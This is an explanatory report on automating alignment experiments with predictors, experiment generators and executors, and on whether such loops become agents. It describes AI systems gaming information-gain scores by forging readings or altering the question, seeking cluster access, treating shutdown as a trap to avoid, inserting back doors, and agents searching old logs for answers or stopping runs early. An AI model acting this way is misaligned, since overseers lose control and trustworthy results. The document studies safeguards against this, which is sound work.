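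A GFlowNet learns to draw objects with probability proportional to a reward. Suppose only three runs would provide any information. Switching off head A in layer 1 would give 0.4 bits, head B in layer 1 would give 0.1, and head A in layer 2 would give 0.2. With these values as rewards, a trained GFlowNet would propose the runs with probabilities of 4/7, 1/7 and 2/7, while an ordinary optimizer would return the first one every time.

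Jain, Deleu and colleagues (2023), in *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, argue that variety is valuable when the reward is an imperfect measure of what researchers want. In drug discovery, the molecule that binds best to its target might be toxic, so chemists want to test several different kinds. Variety is useful in candidate experiments for the same reason, since the highest score might be wrong.

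The "flow" in the name refers to how a GFlowNet builds an object one piece at a time, like water running through pipes from an empty specification to the finished ones. In the example, 0.7 units enter, with 0.5 going to layer 1 and 0.2 to layer 2. From layer 1, 0.4 goes to head A and 0.1 to head B. The generator makes each choice in proportion to the flow, so it picks layer 1 with probability 5/7 and then head A with probability 4/5, for a combined probability of 4/7.

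With millions of runs, nobody can add up the flows, so a neural network estimates them. Training corrects the network when the flow into an unfinished specification differs from the flow out, or when the flow into a finished one differs from its reward. The network can thus learn from a few finished examples that a layer is promising, without visiting every run in it.

When most runs are uninformative, a generator that proposes runs in exact proportion to their reward can end up proposing mostly uninformative ones. Suppose a million runs are worth 0.001 bits each and a hundred are worth 0.4 bits each. The first group totals 1,000 bits of reward and the second totals 40, so the generator would propose a run from the first group 96% of the time. Squaring the rewards would reduce that to about 6%. Bengio and colleagues ask only that the probability of proposing a run rise with its information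 gain, which allows adjustments like this.

The generator also needs a cheap source of rewards, because calculating the expected information gain of every run it tries would be slow. Bengio and colleagues would therefore train another network, the information gain estimator, to read the specification of a run and output its expected information gain. The full procedure is as follows:

1. The current generator draws a candidate run, in an exploratory mode that favors less familiar choices.
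2. Scientist AI draws a theory that is relevant to the run, choosing each theory with its posterior probability.
3. Scientist AI draws an outcome, supposing that the theory is true and that somebody carries out the run.
4. Code divides the probability of that outcome under the theory by its overall probability, and takes the logarithm. The result is the target for this case.
5. The estimator trains on many such cases, learning to predict the target from the specification alone.
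6. The generator trains with the estimator's output as its reward.

Run A from the refusal example illustrates the fourth and fifth steps. The two theories are equally likely, and the probability that refusals collapse is 0.9 under the one-direction theory, 0.2 under the other and 0.55 overall. If the procedure draws the one-direction theory and then a collapse, the target is log₂(0.9/0.55), or 0.71 bits. If it draws the same theory but refusals continue, the target is log₂(0.1/0.45), or −2.17 bits.

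| Theory drawn | Outcome drawn | How often | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction | Refusals collapse | 45% | 0.71 bits |
| One direction | Refusals continue | 5% | −2.17 bits |
| Many directions | Refusals collapse | 10% | −1.46 bits |
| Many directions | Refusals continue | 40% | 0.83 bits |

The average of the targets, weighted by how often each comes up, is 0.40 bits, which is the expected information gain of run A. The estimator's only input is the specification, so its answer can't depend on which row a case came from. If training penalizes the square of its error, its best answer is the average. Individual targets are noisy, so it would take about 300 cases to find the average for this one run to within roughly 0.05 bits. The estimator therefore saves work only if what it learns about one run carries over to similar ones.

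A predictor can't sample theories or outcomes itself, but code with a random number generator can sample them from a written list. The proposal applies the guardrail to the generator and excludes runs that would tamper with the source of the information. Whether a generator trained on a reward could develop goals of its own is a separate question.

Bengio and colleagues have not tested this procedure, but other work supports parts of it. Jain and colleagues describe how GFlowNets have been used successfully to generate varied candidates in scientific problems. Igoe and colleagues provide some evidence for the third step. They trained a language model to simulate experimental outcomes, and this led to better choices of experiment than drawing outcomes from existing data. It is harder to show that a generator and an estimator, both trained on a predictor's probabilities, would propose better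 experiments than people or a template search.

### Generating an interpretability experiment

For the refusal question, a specification has to be precise enough for code to run the experiment and for the predictor to forecast the result. It might contain the following:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | One exact saved version of the weights |
| Place | Layer 14, at the last word of the request |
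| Target | Direction 212 from a prepared library |
| Operation | Remove it, amplify it by a stated factor, or replace it with its value on another prompt |
| Prompts | 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones |
| Comparison | The same operation on a random direction |
| Measurement | The share of answers that a named program counts as refusals |
| Possible outcomes | Refusals fall by less than 10%, by 10% to 50%, or by more than 50% |

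The generator would fill in the rows one at a time, and code would block impossible choices, such as a layer the model doesn't have.

The theories may be too vague. "Refusal depends on one direction" doesn't specify which direction, or whether removing it at layer 14 should have more effect than at layer 20. The predictor might then give nearly the same forecasts under both theories for almost every specification, so nearly all the rewards would be close to zero and the generator would have little to learn from. The researchers would first need more specific theories, such as "refusal depends on a direction that forms between layers 12 and 16".

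Choosing a target is also difficult, because a direction in a large model consists of thousands of numbers and a random one will almost certainly do nothing interesting. The table therefore refers to a library of directions. Building the library takes separate experiments, and the generator can choose only directions that are in it.

The estimator also goes out of date. It learns each run's value given the current probabilities of the theories, and every result changes those probabilities. Once run A has settled whether one direction is responsible, similar runs are worth much less, but the estimator will keep rating them highly until someone retrains it. The researchers could instead include the probabilities in its input, but then it would need many more training cases.

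For small interventions, the generator may take more time than it saves. If switching off a head and repeating the test takes ten seconds, testing all 1,024 heads takes less than three hours. Testing every pair would take about two months, so a generator could be useful there, since some heads may only matter in combination. Training runs are much more expensive, so a generator could save more there, but the procedure relies on the predictor's forecasts under each theory, which may be less reliable for a long training run than for a small intervention.

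The generator will also favor runs whose value the estimator overstates. A simple safeguard is to use the generator only to make a shortlist, then have ordinary code recalculate each shortlisted run's score directly from the predictor's probabilities.

### Language models as ready-made generators

Researchers could skip this training and ask an existing language model to suggest the next experiment. *BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works in ten simulated environments based on scientific models, including the spread of a disease, the growth of an animal population, and people's choices between money now and money later. A language model could run up to ten experiments in each environment, choosing them in plain language. Because the researchers knew the scientific model behind each environment, they could calculate the expected information gain of every experiment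 and compare it with that of the best of 100 random designs.

GPT-4o came closest to this standard among the six language models the researchers tested, but they concluded that all six struggled. More experiments didn't always help. After ten experiments, GPT-4o's error in predicting a bird population fell from 1.95 to −0.57, but its error in predicting choices about money rose from 0.32 to 0.87. Lower is better on this scale, and 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average. Telling the models what the environment represented often made their predictions worse, in some cases because they made a strong assumption and didn't revise it. Letting GPT-4o write and fit statistical models didn't consistently improve its results either. BoxingGym supplied the basic form of each experiment, so the models never had to design one from scratch.

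GPT-4o is an old model, but later work supports the same conclusion. According to *SlowLab* (2026), a 2025 study of gene and molecule experiments by Gupta and colleagues found that language models were insensitive to experimental feedback and did worse than classical methods. The gap between Ibis0 and the commercial models in 2026 suggests that newer models still choose experiments poorly when researchers simply ask them to.

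Language models seem to do better when they supply ideas and code chooses between them. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) uses a small language model to propose many possible mechanisms. A larger one turns them into a main hypothesis and several alternatives, and suggests a region in which to look for a useful experiment. Code then picks the experiment in that region for which the mechanisms' predictions differ most. After each result, the system refits the mechanisms to the data and repeats the fit on random resamples to check whether the answer is stable. Once its confidence in one mechanism is high enough, it switches to experiments that determine the details.

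The researchers compared the system with several alternatives on three sets of simulated problems. In the first, the task was to find altered laws of physics that a model couldn't have memorized. The other two involved chemical reactions and gene networks. The figures below show how often each method recovered the exact form of the law or the exact network.

| | Physics laws | Reaction laws | Gene networks |
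|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AutoSciLab | 67.6% | 35.1% | 31.1% |
| Bayesian experimental design | 11.1% | 31.6% | Not tested |
| Language model alone | 6.5% | 0% | 0% |

The language model in the last row was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so that row is weak evidence about current models. But LLM-AutoSciLab used the same main model, so the difference comes from the system around it. Removing the selection by disagreement substantially reduced performance on all three sets of problems.

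The language model's ideas helped on the hardest reaction laws, where LLM-AutoSciLab recovered 42.9% and Bayesian experimental design recovered none. On the easiest, the Bayesian method did better, recovering 77.8% against 55.6%. Kabra and colleagues suggest that it failed on the hardest because the true laws lay outside its fixed set of candidates. Template search combined with theories from a language model may do about as well as LLM-AutoSciLab. In Murphy's comparison of the two systems on three example reaction laws, each predicted two accurately enough to pass after 15 experiments, though not the same two.

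These comparisons all used simulators. The main tests of LLM-AutoSciLab also had no measurement noise. When the researchers added noise, LLM-AutoSciLab recovered the exact gene network much less often.

### Which of these systems are agents

The systems differ in how much of the choice they leave to a language model.

| System | Source of candidates | What picks the run | Role of the language model |
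|---|---|---|---|
| BoxingGym's main test | Language model | Language model | Acts as an agent |
| LLM-AutoSciLab | Region named by a language model | Code | Writes theories and steers the search |
| Model Discovery Agent | Template | Code | Writes theories |
| ATLAS | Template | Code | None |
| Ibis0 | Published biology data | Code | Returns probabilities |

A language model chooses each experiment itself only in BoxingGym. Ibis0 best fits the definition of a predictor. Its researchers trained some versions with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its outputs, but the reward depended only on how close each probability came to an answer already on record, as consequence-invariance requires.

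A system can be an agent even when none of its parts is, as with a scaffold around a predictor. ATLAS contains no language model, yet its loop chooses experiments, runs them and uses the results to pursue a fixed aim. The loops in Murphy's system and LLM-AutoSciLab also do this. All three can launch each experiment without anyone's approval, which is harmless when the experiment is a query to a simulator. If it were a training job on a company's computers, someone would have to decide what is allowed to launch it.

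## Who carries out the experiment: people, fixed pipelines and narrow tools

A simulator returns a result as soon as a program queries it. An alignment experiment takes more work, because someone or something has to turn a written specification into a working job on real computers. This executor needs access to those computers, so the choice of executor affects safety as well as speed.

### What carrying out a run involves

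The first task is to write the code. In run A of the refusal example, the code usually removes the direction by subtracting the part of each activation vector that points along it. If a is the activation vector and r is a vector of length 1 in the chosen direction, the new vector is

$$a' = a - (a \cdot r)\,r$$

A specification may name the layer and the position in the request, but the programmer still has to decide whether to repeat the subtraction for every word of the model's answer. The two versions could give very different refusal rates.

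The second task is to prepare the data. In the comparison of training recipes, the false claims in the sycophancy test must not appear in the training examples. If one of the two training sets contains corrections of those claims, the model trained on that set will look less sycophantic regardless of the recipe's effect.

Someone then has to launch the job, which means reserving chips, supplying passwords or access keys, and committing part of a budget. Long jobs often crash, and repairs can change the experiment. For example, when a training job runs out of memory, a common fix is to process fewer examples at a time, which also changes how the model learns. If only one of the two copies gets this fix, the experiment compares copies that differ in two ways instead of one.

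The executor also has to check that the code tested what the researchers meant to test. One quick check for run A is to set the strength of the intervention to zero and confirm that the answers match the untouched model's. Another is to remove a direction whose effect is already known. If removing it changes nothing, the code may be acting on the wrong layer or may not be running at all.

The last task is to record the script, the settings, the random seed and the raw answers. The raw answers matter because a later round of training could include them as facts, whereas it would include an engineer's summary only as a claim.

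### Comparing the executors

Researchers and engineers can carry out the whole experiment themselves. They can also build a fixed pipeline, a program that runs one type of experiment from a filled-in form. A common kind is the hyperparameter sweeper, which launches the same training job many times with different settings. For example, a short file listing five learning rates, four data mixes and three random seeds produces 60 jobs.

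A narrow tool is a model trained for one job, such as labelling answers as refusals or translating specifications into code for one software library. A coding model is a general language model that can write almost any script. In this comparison, it only writes the script, and a person reads and launches it. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| | Researchers and engineers | Fixed pipeline | Narrow tool | Coding model, person launches |
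|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write code | Any experiment, slowly | Only what its template covers | Only for its own task | Almost any experiment, quickly |
| Prepare data | Can notice odd examples | Repeats the same steps | Can label or filter | Writes the preparation code |
| Launch | Yes | Yes, within a quota | No | The person does it |
| Handle crashes | Find the cause and repair it | Retries or stops | Rarely | Suggests a repair |
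| Check the test | Know what they meant | Runs built-in checks | Flags one kind of error | Writes checks that a person must review |
| Record | Often leave gaps | Saves the same things every time | Saves its own labels | Depends on the script |
| What it can change | Anything their accounts allow | Files and compute within set limits | Its own output | Anything the approved script can reach |
| Human time | Hours to weeks per run | Days to build, minutes per run | Weeks to train and test, little per use | Minutes to hours of reading per script |

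The safety of the approach in the last column depends on how carefully a person reads the code. Someone who approves a thousand lines in two minutes has checked very little. It helps to let the coding model make only small changes to a script that people already trust, so the reviewer has a few new lines to read instead of a whole program.

A pipeline can do little that its builders did not foresee, but it will repeat a mistake in every run. If its refusal counter mislabels polite refusals as answers, all 60 jobs in the sweep will be wrong in the same way, and the consistent results will look reliable.

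### The case for narrow tools

Bengio and colleagues (2025) argued that most of the loss-of-control dangers they describe require an AI system to have intelligence, goals, and ways of acting on the world. Removing any one of these should therefore remove most of the risk. A narrow agent still has goals and can act, but its knowledge is limited to one domain. Developers can build one by training on limited data for a specific task, or through distillation, in which a small model is trained on the outputs of a larger one. The paper gives self-driving cars as an example of a narrow system that acts.

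The same paper suggests restricting the actions an agent can take, keeping its plans short, and using a trustworthy predictor to check its actions. All three are practical for an executor. A tool that converts specifications into intervention code needs no internet access and finishes once it has written the code. Bengio and colleagues require a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, and a predictor could more easily meet that standard for a tool that only writes intervention code than for a leading general coding model.

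Bengio and colleagues concede that narrowness does not entirely eliminate the risks of agency. Alignment research adds a further difficulty, because the narrow domain is the code that trains and tests AI systems. Unlike a chess program, a tool that specializes in this code would learn a great deal that could help it interfere with its successor. Distillation could also pass on unwanted behaviour from the larger model. Bengio and colleagues would distil from the non-agentic Scientist AI, which nobody has built yet, so a laboratory that wanted such a tool today would probably have to distil from an ordinary language model.

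Narrow tools will also handle crashes poorly. Finding out why a job failed can require knowledge of the hardware, the software library, the data and the purpose of the experiment, and a tool with all this knowledge would no longer be very narrow.

### Can design and execution be separated?

All of these arrangements rely on one party carrying out another's experiment without changing it. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested this as part of a larger forecasting study, *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* They had two language models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3, propose changes to small machine-learning programs on three tasks. Each model then implemented its own ideas and the other's.

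It made little difference which model wrote the code. For 58 of the 66 ideas, the two versions scored within 0.25 standard deviations of each other, where one standard deviation is the typical spread of score changes on that task. For 25 ideas, the scores were identical. However, Fable was much better than Kimi at forecasting results in the same study.

The few large differences had two main causes. Some descriptions left choices open, such as which additional data to use, so the two models in effect ran different experiments. Other runs failed with one of the models. In one kind of failure, a model set its own time limit, stopped before training had finished, and submitted a trivial prediction.

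These results suggest that handing over a precise description for someone else to implement will usually not change the result. The study prompted the proposing model to suggest one change at a time and to name the exact models, features and settings, so that another engineer could work from the description alone. One proposal in the main dataset specified the line of code to replace and the new value, which left the implementer far less to decide than an instruction such as "Train the model to be less sycophantic" would.

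The agreement is also less impressive than it looks. Many ideas in the study's main dataset changed the score by less than 0.25 standard deviations. If the ideas in the swap test were similar, two implementations could agree because neither had much effect. The runs were small too, limited to 15 minutes each, and none trained a language model.

Matching scores also don't show what else the code does. An implementation with a back door could score the same as a clean one. Bansal and colleagues did take one precaution that alignment researchers could copy. Instead of letting the implementer report its own score, they had a separate evaluator run the training script, ignore any existing results file, and calculate the score.

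Researchers could also use the swap as a routine test. Two executors would implement the same specification independently, and any disagreement would point to a bug or a gap in the specification. For an intervention on a network, the test would take little compute, and the two results should agree almost exactly because the weights and questions determine them. For a training run, the test would double the compute. It would be a weak defence against sabotage if both executors were copies of the same untrusted model.

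ARIA's test system, Albert, divides the work among five roles played by language models. An Explorer makes the first observations. A Theorist then proposes several hypotheses with experiments to test them, and a Director picks one. A Technician carries out the chosen experiment with the instruments provided, and is instructed to follow the plan rather than invent one. When the log grows too long, a Chronicler summarizes it.

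ARIA separated the roles to make failures easier to trace. When Albert fails, its designers can often tell whether the hypotheses were bad, the Director chose the wrong experiment, the Technician carried it out badly, or the summary left out something important. Such omissions matter if researchers learn from odd details they notice while running an experiment. Albert's Theorist sees the recent raw log, so an unexpected reading can still influence the next hypothesis, but the reading may be lost once the log is compressed.

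The separation is incomplete because the Explorer both decides what to observe and uses the instruments. The Technician's limits also come from an instruction, and ARIA's early runs show why instructions are not enough. When old logs or shared folders were visible, some agents searched previous attempts for answers instead of relying on new experiments. ARIA then sandboxed each run so that agents could not reach the old files. A technician role for alignment experiments would need similar limits on its accounts and files.

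Letting the models write code blurred the separation further. In a second benchmark, ARIA asked Albert to find a good material by adjusting 40 ingredients, with a penalty for using too many experiments. Some models wrote short scripts that tested a few candidates at a time, while others wrote large optimizers that ran many more experiments and often hit the time limit. With code, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average, but it used about 159 experiments per attempt, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. The scripts were supposed to help with execution, but they also determined how many experiments to run and where to look, which is part of the design.

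Restricting the executor to a fixed menu of instruments would prevent this, but it may hurt performance. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *An AI Scientist Benchmark*, a parallel account of the same project, report early signs that calling each instrument separately can sometimes make a model's performance worse and more variable, though they say their own implementation might be the cause. All of Albert's instruments were simulated, so the Technician never had to deal with a broken machine or a crashed job.

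### The harm check before launch

Whoever writes the code, the scaffold can use the predictor as a guardrail before anything runs, as it does before releasing an answer. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues give the exact rule for answers. The predictor estimates the probability of the specified harm, H, twice, once supposing that the scaffold releases the answer and once supposing that it withholds it. The rule compares the two on the log-odds scale, where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)):

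$$\Delta = \max\big(0,\ \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{withhold})\big)$$

Here c is the context, which can include earlier answers. If Δ is at or above a threshold α, the scaffold returns "no prediction" instead of the answer.

A forecast about an experiment can be harmful even if nobody runs the experiment. If the predictor is almost certain that removing a particular direction would disable refusals in a model anyone can download, releasing that forecast gives people a way to remove the model's safeguards.

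The scaffold can apply the same rule to a job by comparing launching it with not launching it. In an invented example, suppose H is that a job copies a model's weights to a computer outside the laboratory, and α is 1. If launching a job would raise the probability of H from 0.01% to 0.1%, Δ is 2.3 and the scaffold refuses. If launching it would raise the probability from 20% to 25%, Δ is only 0.29 and the scaffold approves, although this adds over 50 times as much probability of harm as in the first case.

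The simpler rule in the 2025 proposal withheld an answer when the estimated probability of harm exceeded a threshold. With a threshold of 10%, this would block the second job, but also every harmless job while the background risk stayed at 20%. A laboratory could use both rules, and stop to investigate if the background risk alone triggered the simpler one.

Bengio and colleagues note that their rule assumes withholding is the safe option. This usually holds for experiments, because a job that never starts cannot copy anything. But if the proposed run would test a model already in public use for a suspected flaw, refusing the run could leave the flaw in place. They say such cases need separate analysis.

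Small risks can also add up. Suppose ten runs each raise the log-odds of H by 0.9, just under the threshold, and the effects accumulate. Together they would raise a probability of 0.01% to about 45%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second, system-wide limit on the total increase over a whole deployment. One option they mention is to divide a total risk budget among the releases, but they leave the details to future work. A hyperparameter sweep could run into this problem by launching 60 jobs that each look acceptable.

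The scaffold should submit the finished script to the predictor and launch exactly that version. If the predictor assesses only the written specification and a coding model then writes the script, the predictor has not assessed the code that will run. Even an assessed script could download other software while running and do things that were not in the text the predictor received, so the job should have no network access or use only software that people have already checked.

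People could audit the list of harms and the threshold, but the probabilities still come from the predictor. The 2026 paper's safety argument does not cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, and the predictor is likely to have little data about a new kind of training run.

### Human time as the bottleneck

Critics can object that people will become the bottleneck. If a predictor can score thousands of experiments in a day but people can carry out only ten, most of the predictor's speed is wasted, and a laboratory that lets agents run their own experiments will move faster.

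Human time is most likely to limit research that consists of many short runs, such as interventions on a network. Bansal and colleagues collected 288 ideas with a limit of 15 minutes per run, so the runs took at most 72 hours of machine time. If a person had spent an hour writing and checking the code for each idea, that would have taken 288 hours, or about seven working weeks. A full day of preparation adds proportionally much less to a training run that occupies a cluster for two weeks.

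Short runs are also the easiest to automate. Once researchers have built and tested a pipeline for switching off attention heads, it can work through all 1,024 in a model without further help. They can submit the experiment template for a single harm check, with limits on what its blanks may contain, and count each run against a shared risk budget. People would then only need to look at runs that failed or gave strange results.

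A fixed pipeline can handle routine runs, but research also includes runs that don't fit a template. Suppose a team spends 80% of its execution time on routine runs and 20% on unusual ones. A pipeline that eliminated all the routine work would let the team do at most five times as many experiments in the same mix, because the unusual ones would still take as long as before. For comparison, ARIA's materials benchmark included a similar pipeline, an optimizer that its researchers built with a coding tool after they had understood the problem. ARIA notes that in real research the space of options may be poorly defined, the instruments may change and the goal may shift. When that happens, a fixed program stops being useful until someone rewrites it.

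Coding models can reduce the time people spend on the unusual 20%, since reading a script takes less time than writing one. They save less time as scripts get longer and the stakes get higher, because people have to read more carefully.

Counting human time can also distort the choice of experiments. If the scaffold divides each experiment's expected information by the resources it uses, including researchers' hours, it will favor experiments the pipelines can already run. Run E from the refusal example would rank even lower, because someone has to rewrite its requests by hand. A group that reserves a tenth of its runs for experiments its theories predict will be uninformative should reserve some of its researchers' hours for them too.

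## Whether choosing experiments and learning from them creates an agent

A loop like ATLAS launches its own experiments. Before connecting one to a real computing cluster, a laboratory should know how dangerous the aim of learning as much as possible can become, and whether training on the results could give the predictor an aim of its own.

### Three conditions for agency

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described agency as a combination of three properties, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Intelligence is the ability to gain knowledge and reason with it. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another when all else is equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it would acquire one if its designers artificially gave one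 class twice the weight of another. A goal also requires a persistent state, because the system has to keep track of what it is pursuing.

The table applies these conditions to an experiment-choosing system with increasing amounts of automation.

| | Affordances | Goal-directedness | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor alone | Returns a number | None, if training works as intended | Broad |
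| Scaffold that ranks runs for people | Shows people a list | Prefers informative runs | Draws on the predictor |
| Scaffold that also launches runs | Whatever the jobs can reach | Prefers informative runs | Draws on the predictor |

The scaffold's preference for informative runs is an unusual goal. Swapping the names of the theories leaves every entropy unchanged, so the scaffold has no preference about which theory is true. But it does prefer that the question be settled rather than left open, and that is a goal by the standard applied to the chess program.

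The log of results also provides the persistent state. Bengio and colleagues explain that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations back into the next query. The experimental cycle does this whenever it puts the latest result into the next question. A loop that launches its own runs therefore meets all three conditions to some degree. Its affordances are tiny if it has a template of forty interventions and no network access, but not if it has a coding model and a company's cluster.

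### Knowledge as a goal

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes an ideal agent that values only what it learns. The agent assigns a probability to every world it might be in, then chooses the actions it expects to rule out as many of those worlds as possible. This version assumes worlds without chance. In a random world, an agent that simply seeks surprising observations could watch coin tosses forever.

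Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replaced surprise with expected information gain, which gives noise no value. They proved that their agent learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take, and showed that it avoids traps, meaning situations it could never leave. These qualities are useful in a scientist, but such an agent would also treat being switched off as a trap to avoid.

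Whether an agent of this kind would gain by tampering with its instruments depends on how it is scored. If code calculates the score in advance from honest forecasts, forging a reading scores zero, because the forged reading would be the same under every theory. If the reward is the recorded change in the probabilities, forging can raise it. Forged results that push a theory from 50% to 99% cut the entropy from 1 bit to 0.08, an apparent gain of 0.92 bits. So the score should come from forecasts made before the run.

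A system can raise a prediction-oriented score in a different way, by changing the answer to the question. In the earlier safety example, the 30% probability that the model is unsafe after release leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty. A run that stripped the refusal training from the release copy would make the answer certain. If the code compares the uncertainty before and after the run, this run scores the full 0.88 bits, while the legitimate test with disguised requests scores only 0.35. To prevent this, the code can calculate both uncertainties assuming the run takes place. The answer is then certain both before and after, so the run scores zero.

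Neither correction stops a system from taking real information it has no right to, such as another team's unpublished results. A correct score rewards taking it, so the laboratory has to rely on access controls and the harm check before launch.

How far ahead the scaffold plans also matters. Suppose it can use a turn either to do a run worth 0.40 bits or to get access to a larger cluster, which yields nothing at first but makes every later run worth 0.71 bits. Suppose also that the runs address separate questions, so their gains add up. Over two turns, doing the runs gives 0.80 bits and getting access first gives 0.71. Over three turns, the totals are 1.20 and 1.42, so a scaffold that plans over three turns gets access first, even though nobody gave it a goal of acquiring resources.

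One-step scoring undervalues checks whose benefit comes later, such as checking whether a program has swapped its labels. A reasonable compromise is to plan two or three steps ahead, choosing only from a list of runs that people have read, which will not include getting access to a larger cluster. A trained generator or policy gives less protection because nobody has seen all the options it could produce.

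### The proposed safeguards against tampering

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues recognised that an AI designing real experiments might try to tamper with its sources of information, and they proposed several safeguards.

The predictor is stateless, which stops a plan from continuing inside it from one query to the next. But unless researchers retrain it after every result, they have to put the log of earlier results into the next query, where it serves as memory. The paper acknowledges that a hidden agent might work out its situation from the wording of a question, and suggests leaving out any reference to the AI itself. This is easy for a question about a protein but much harder in alignment research, where the questions concern training methods, monitoring and sometimes the predictor's own successor. A log that people can read is still safer than a memory they can't, and the scaffold can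 cut the log down to settings and measurements.

They also propose to exclude tampering from the scope of the experiment. This is straightforward with a fixed template, because the form has no field for tampering and the job has no permission to write to the logs, the refusal counter or the list of theories. It is harder with scripts, because interpretability experiments themselves alter the model, so someone has to decide which alterations count as tampering. A workable rule would let a job change the model under study but not anything used to measure it.

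The exclusion could also take a weaker form, asking the predictor to suppose that no tampering occurs. A script that secretly edits the refusal counter would then get the same forecast as an honest script. The edit would not improve the script's forecast, but nobody would be warned about it either. The harm check should therefore leave that supposition out.

The last safeguard is to ask the AI about a hypothetical world that does not contain its own computation, so plans to alter its code would have no effect there. But the AI does run in the real world, possibly on the same cluster as the experiments. A job that fills the shared disk could then crash it, and a forecast about the hypothetical world would omit that risk.

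There is a mathematical problem as well. A conditional probability is a ratio:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \frac{P(Y \text{ and } X)}{P(X)}$$

If the training data rule out the supposition X, the numerator and denominator of the conditional probability given X are both zero. Any answer then satisfies the training objective, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a hidden process could choose among the answers to influence events. Experiments on the predictor itself are an even worse fit, since the supposition removes what the researchers want to study.

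The 2026 paper instead keeps the predictor's released answers inside the modelled world and treats each release as an intervention. Supposing that the scaffold releases a certain number may change the predictor's estimates of later events, but not of earlier ones.

### Whether science needs an agent

Some critics of the 2025 proposal argue that the best way to do science is to seek information actively, so a laboratory that forbids its AI to explore will fall behind one that allows it. A stronger form of the criticism concerns causation. If a component is active whenever a model agrees with a false claim, the component may cause the agreement, the agreement may cause the activity, or something else may cause both. Observation cannot distinguish these possibilities without further assumptions.

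The causal argument is a good one against a predictor that learns only from passive observation, but it doesn't apply to the whole cycle, because there someone does switch off the component. The record of that intervention is equally informative whether a person or an AI ordered it. The speed argument is harder to answer, because people can slow the cycle down.

Bengio and colleagues (2026) reply that the scaffold can do the searching under three conditions. A tool call must reduce the approximation error on the current question, its result may enter the predictor only as context, and the predictor must not be trained to steer the world through its calls. An intervention on a network with known weights fits these conditions well, because running it computes something the weights already determine. A training run that depends on chance supplies new data about the world, so it meets the first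 condition less clearly.

Under the 2026 condition, any trained component that selects tool calls must also define success as improving the training objective. That objective measures how far the predictor is from the ideal posterior on data already collected. The experiment generator proposed in 2025 would instead learn from expected information gain, which concerns data not yet collected, so it is unclear whether the generator meets the condition.

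Critics also question the distinction between predicting and acting. A classifier trained to rate chess moves becomes a chess player once a program plays the move it rates highest, although the classifier itself has not changed. Similarly, a model that predicts the outcomes of experiments becomes part of an experimenter once code launches the run it scores highest.

The criticism is right about the combined system, which plays chess as well as any other program with the same ratings. But the goal of winning is in the code that picks the move. If the programmer changes one line so that the program plays the lowest-rated move, the classifier's ratings stay the same and the program tries to lose. An agent that wanted to win would change its ratings to compensate. Researchers could test a predictor the same way, by asking it the same questions under two scaffolds, one that launches the highest-scoring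 run and one that launches the lowest. An honest predictor's forecasts should not depend on the scaffold. Passing the test would not prove much if the predictor could tell it was being tested.

LawZero proposes keeping any agency in the scaffold. This approach depends on how much people can learn by inspecting the scaffold. The 2026 paper requires audited criteria for every choice the scaffold makes, such as calibration on fixed data and the predictor's estimates of harm. Its examples do not include expected information gain, though that criterion is explicit and easy to audit.

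People can learn the search's goal by auditing its criterion, and that goal cannot change unless someone edits the code. But the audit won't show them which runs the search will pick. Someone who had read every line of ATLAS would probably not have foreseen that it would choose long blocks of rewards with a single gap. The scaffold's choices also depend on forecasts from a large neural network, which nobody can read line by line. People therefore need to inspect the chosen runs as well as the code that chose them.

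### What training may learn from

Training can create a goal even if the finished predictor only answers questions. For example, a predictor rewarded for the long-term accuracy of its forecasts might learn to make the world more predictable. Consequence-invariance is meant to prevent this by barring training signals that depend on the effects of the predictor's answers.

Bengio and colleagues (2026) apply the rule to the training objective, the weight updates and the choice of which saved version to keep, and it covers predicted effects as well as actual ones. Training may still include questions about consequences, and may penalise the predictor for wrongly estimating the chance that a release causes harm, but not because harm occurred.

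They suggest one way to build such an objective, which separates the explanation of past data from predictions about the future:

$$J(Q) = J_{\text{past}}(Q_{\text{past}}; D_n) + J_{\text{future}}(Q_{\text{future}}; \text{sg}(Q_{\text{past}}))$$

Here Dₙ is a fixed dataset of n records, and sg ("stop-gradient") tells the training program to treat its argument as a constant. Errors in predicting the future therefore cannot change the predictor's explanation of the past. The paper does not yet analyse whether this construction meets a stricter, formal version of its rule.

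The rule seems to conflict with the experimental cycle, because the results of runs that the predictor helped to choose are consequences of its answers. According to the 2026 paper, such results may become ordinary records in a larger dataset for a later training run, but may not enter the one under way. The notation reflects this, since the answers of a predictor trained on the first 1,000 records cannot have caused any of those records but may have caused the 1,001st.

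Retraining on the results of chosen experiments therefore satisfies the rule under four conditions. The dataset must stay fixed during each training run. The new dataset must contain all of the old one, so nobody may drop inconvenient results. Each record must be correctly labeled as a measurement or as somebody's claim. Nobody may select a predictor based on the effects of its answers.

A laboratory could easily break the last condition by accident. Suppose it trains two predictors from different random seeds, lets each choose experiments for a month, and keeps the one that made more discoveries. This selects a predictor for its effects on the world. Keeping the one with more accurate forecasts that month also breaks the condition, because a predictor could score well by steering the scaffold towards experiments with easily predicted outcomes. The laboratory can avoid the problem by comparing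 both predictors on the same held-out results, from runs that neither influenced.

The paper leaves open what happens over many rounds. It requires that the data become more and more informative about how the world works, and that nobody has selected them to make the resulting predictor cause a particular effect. The paper describes such selection as difficult and very unlikely to happen by accident, but does not analyze how to protect against it. The first requirement can fail without any bad intent. A one-step rule that repeats the same experiment forever, as in the example by Ma and colleagues, will never supply the missing information.

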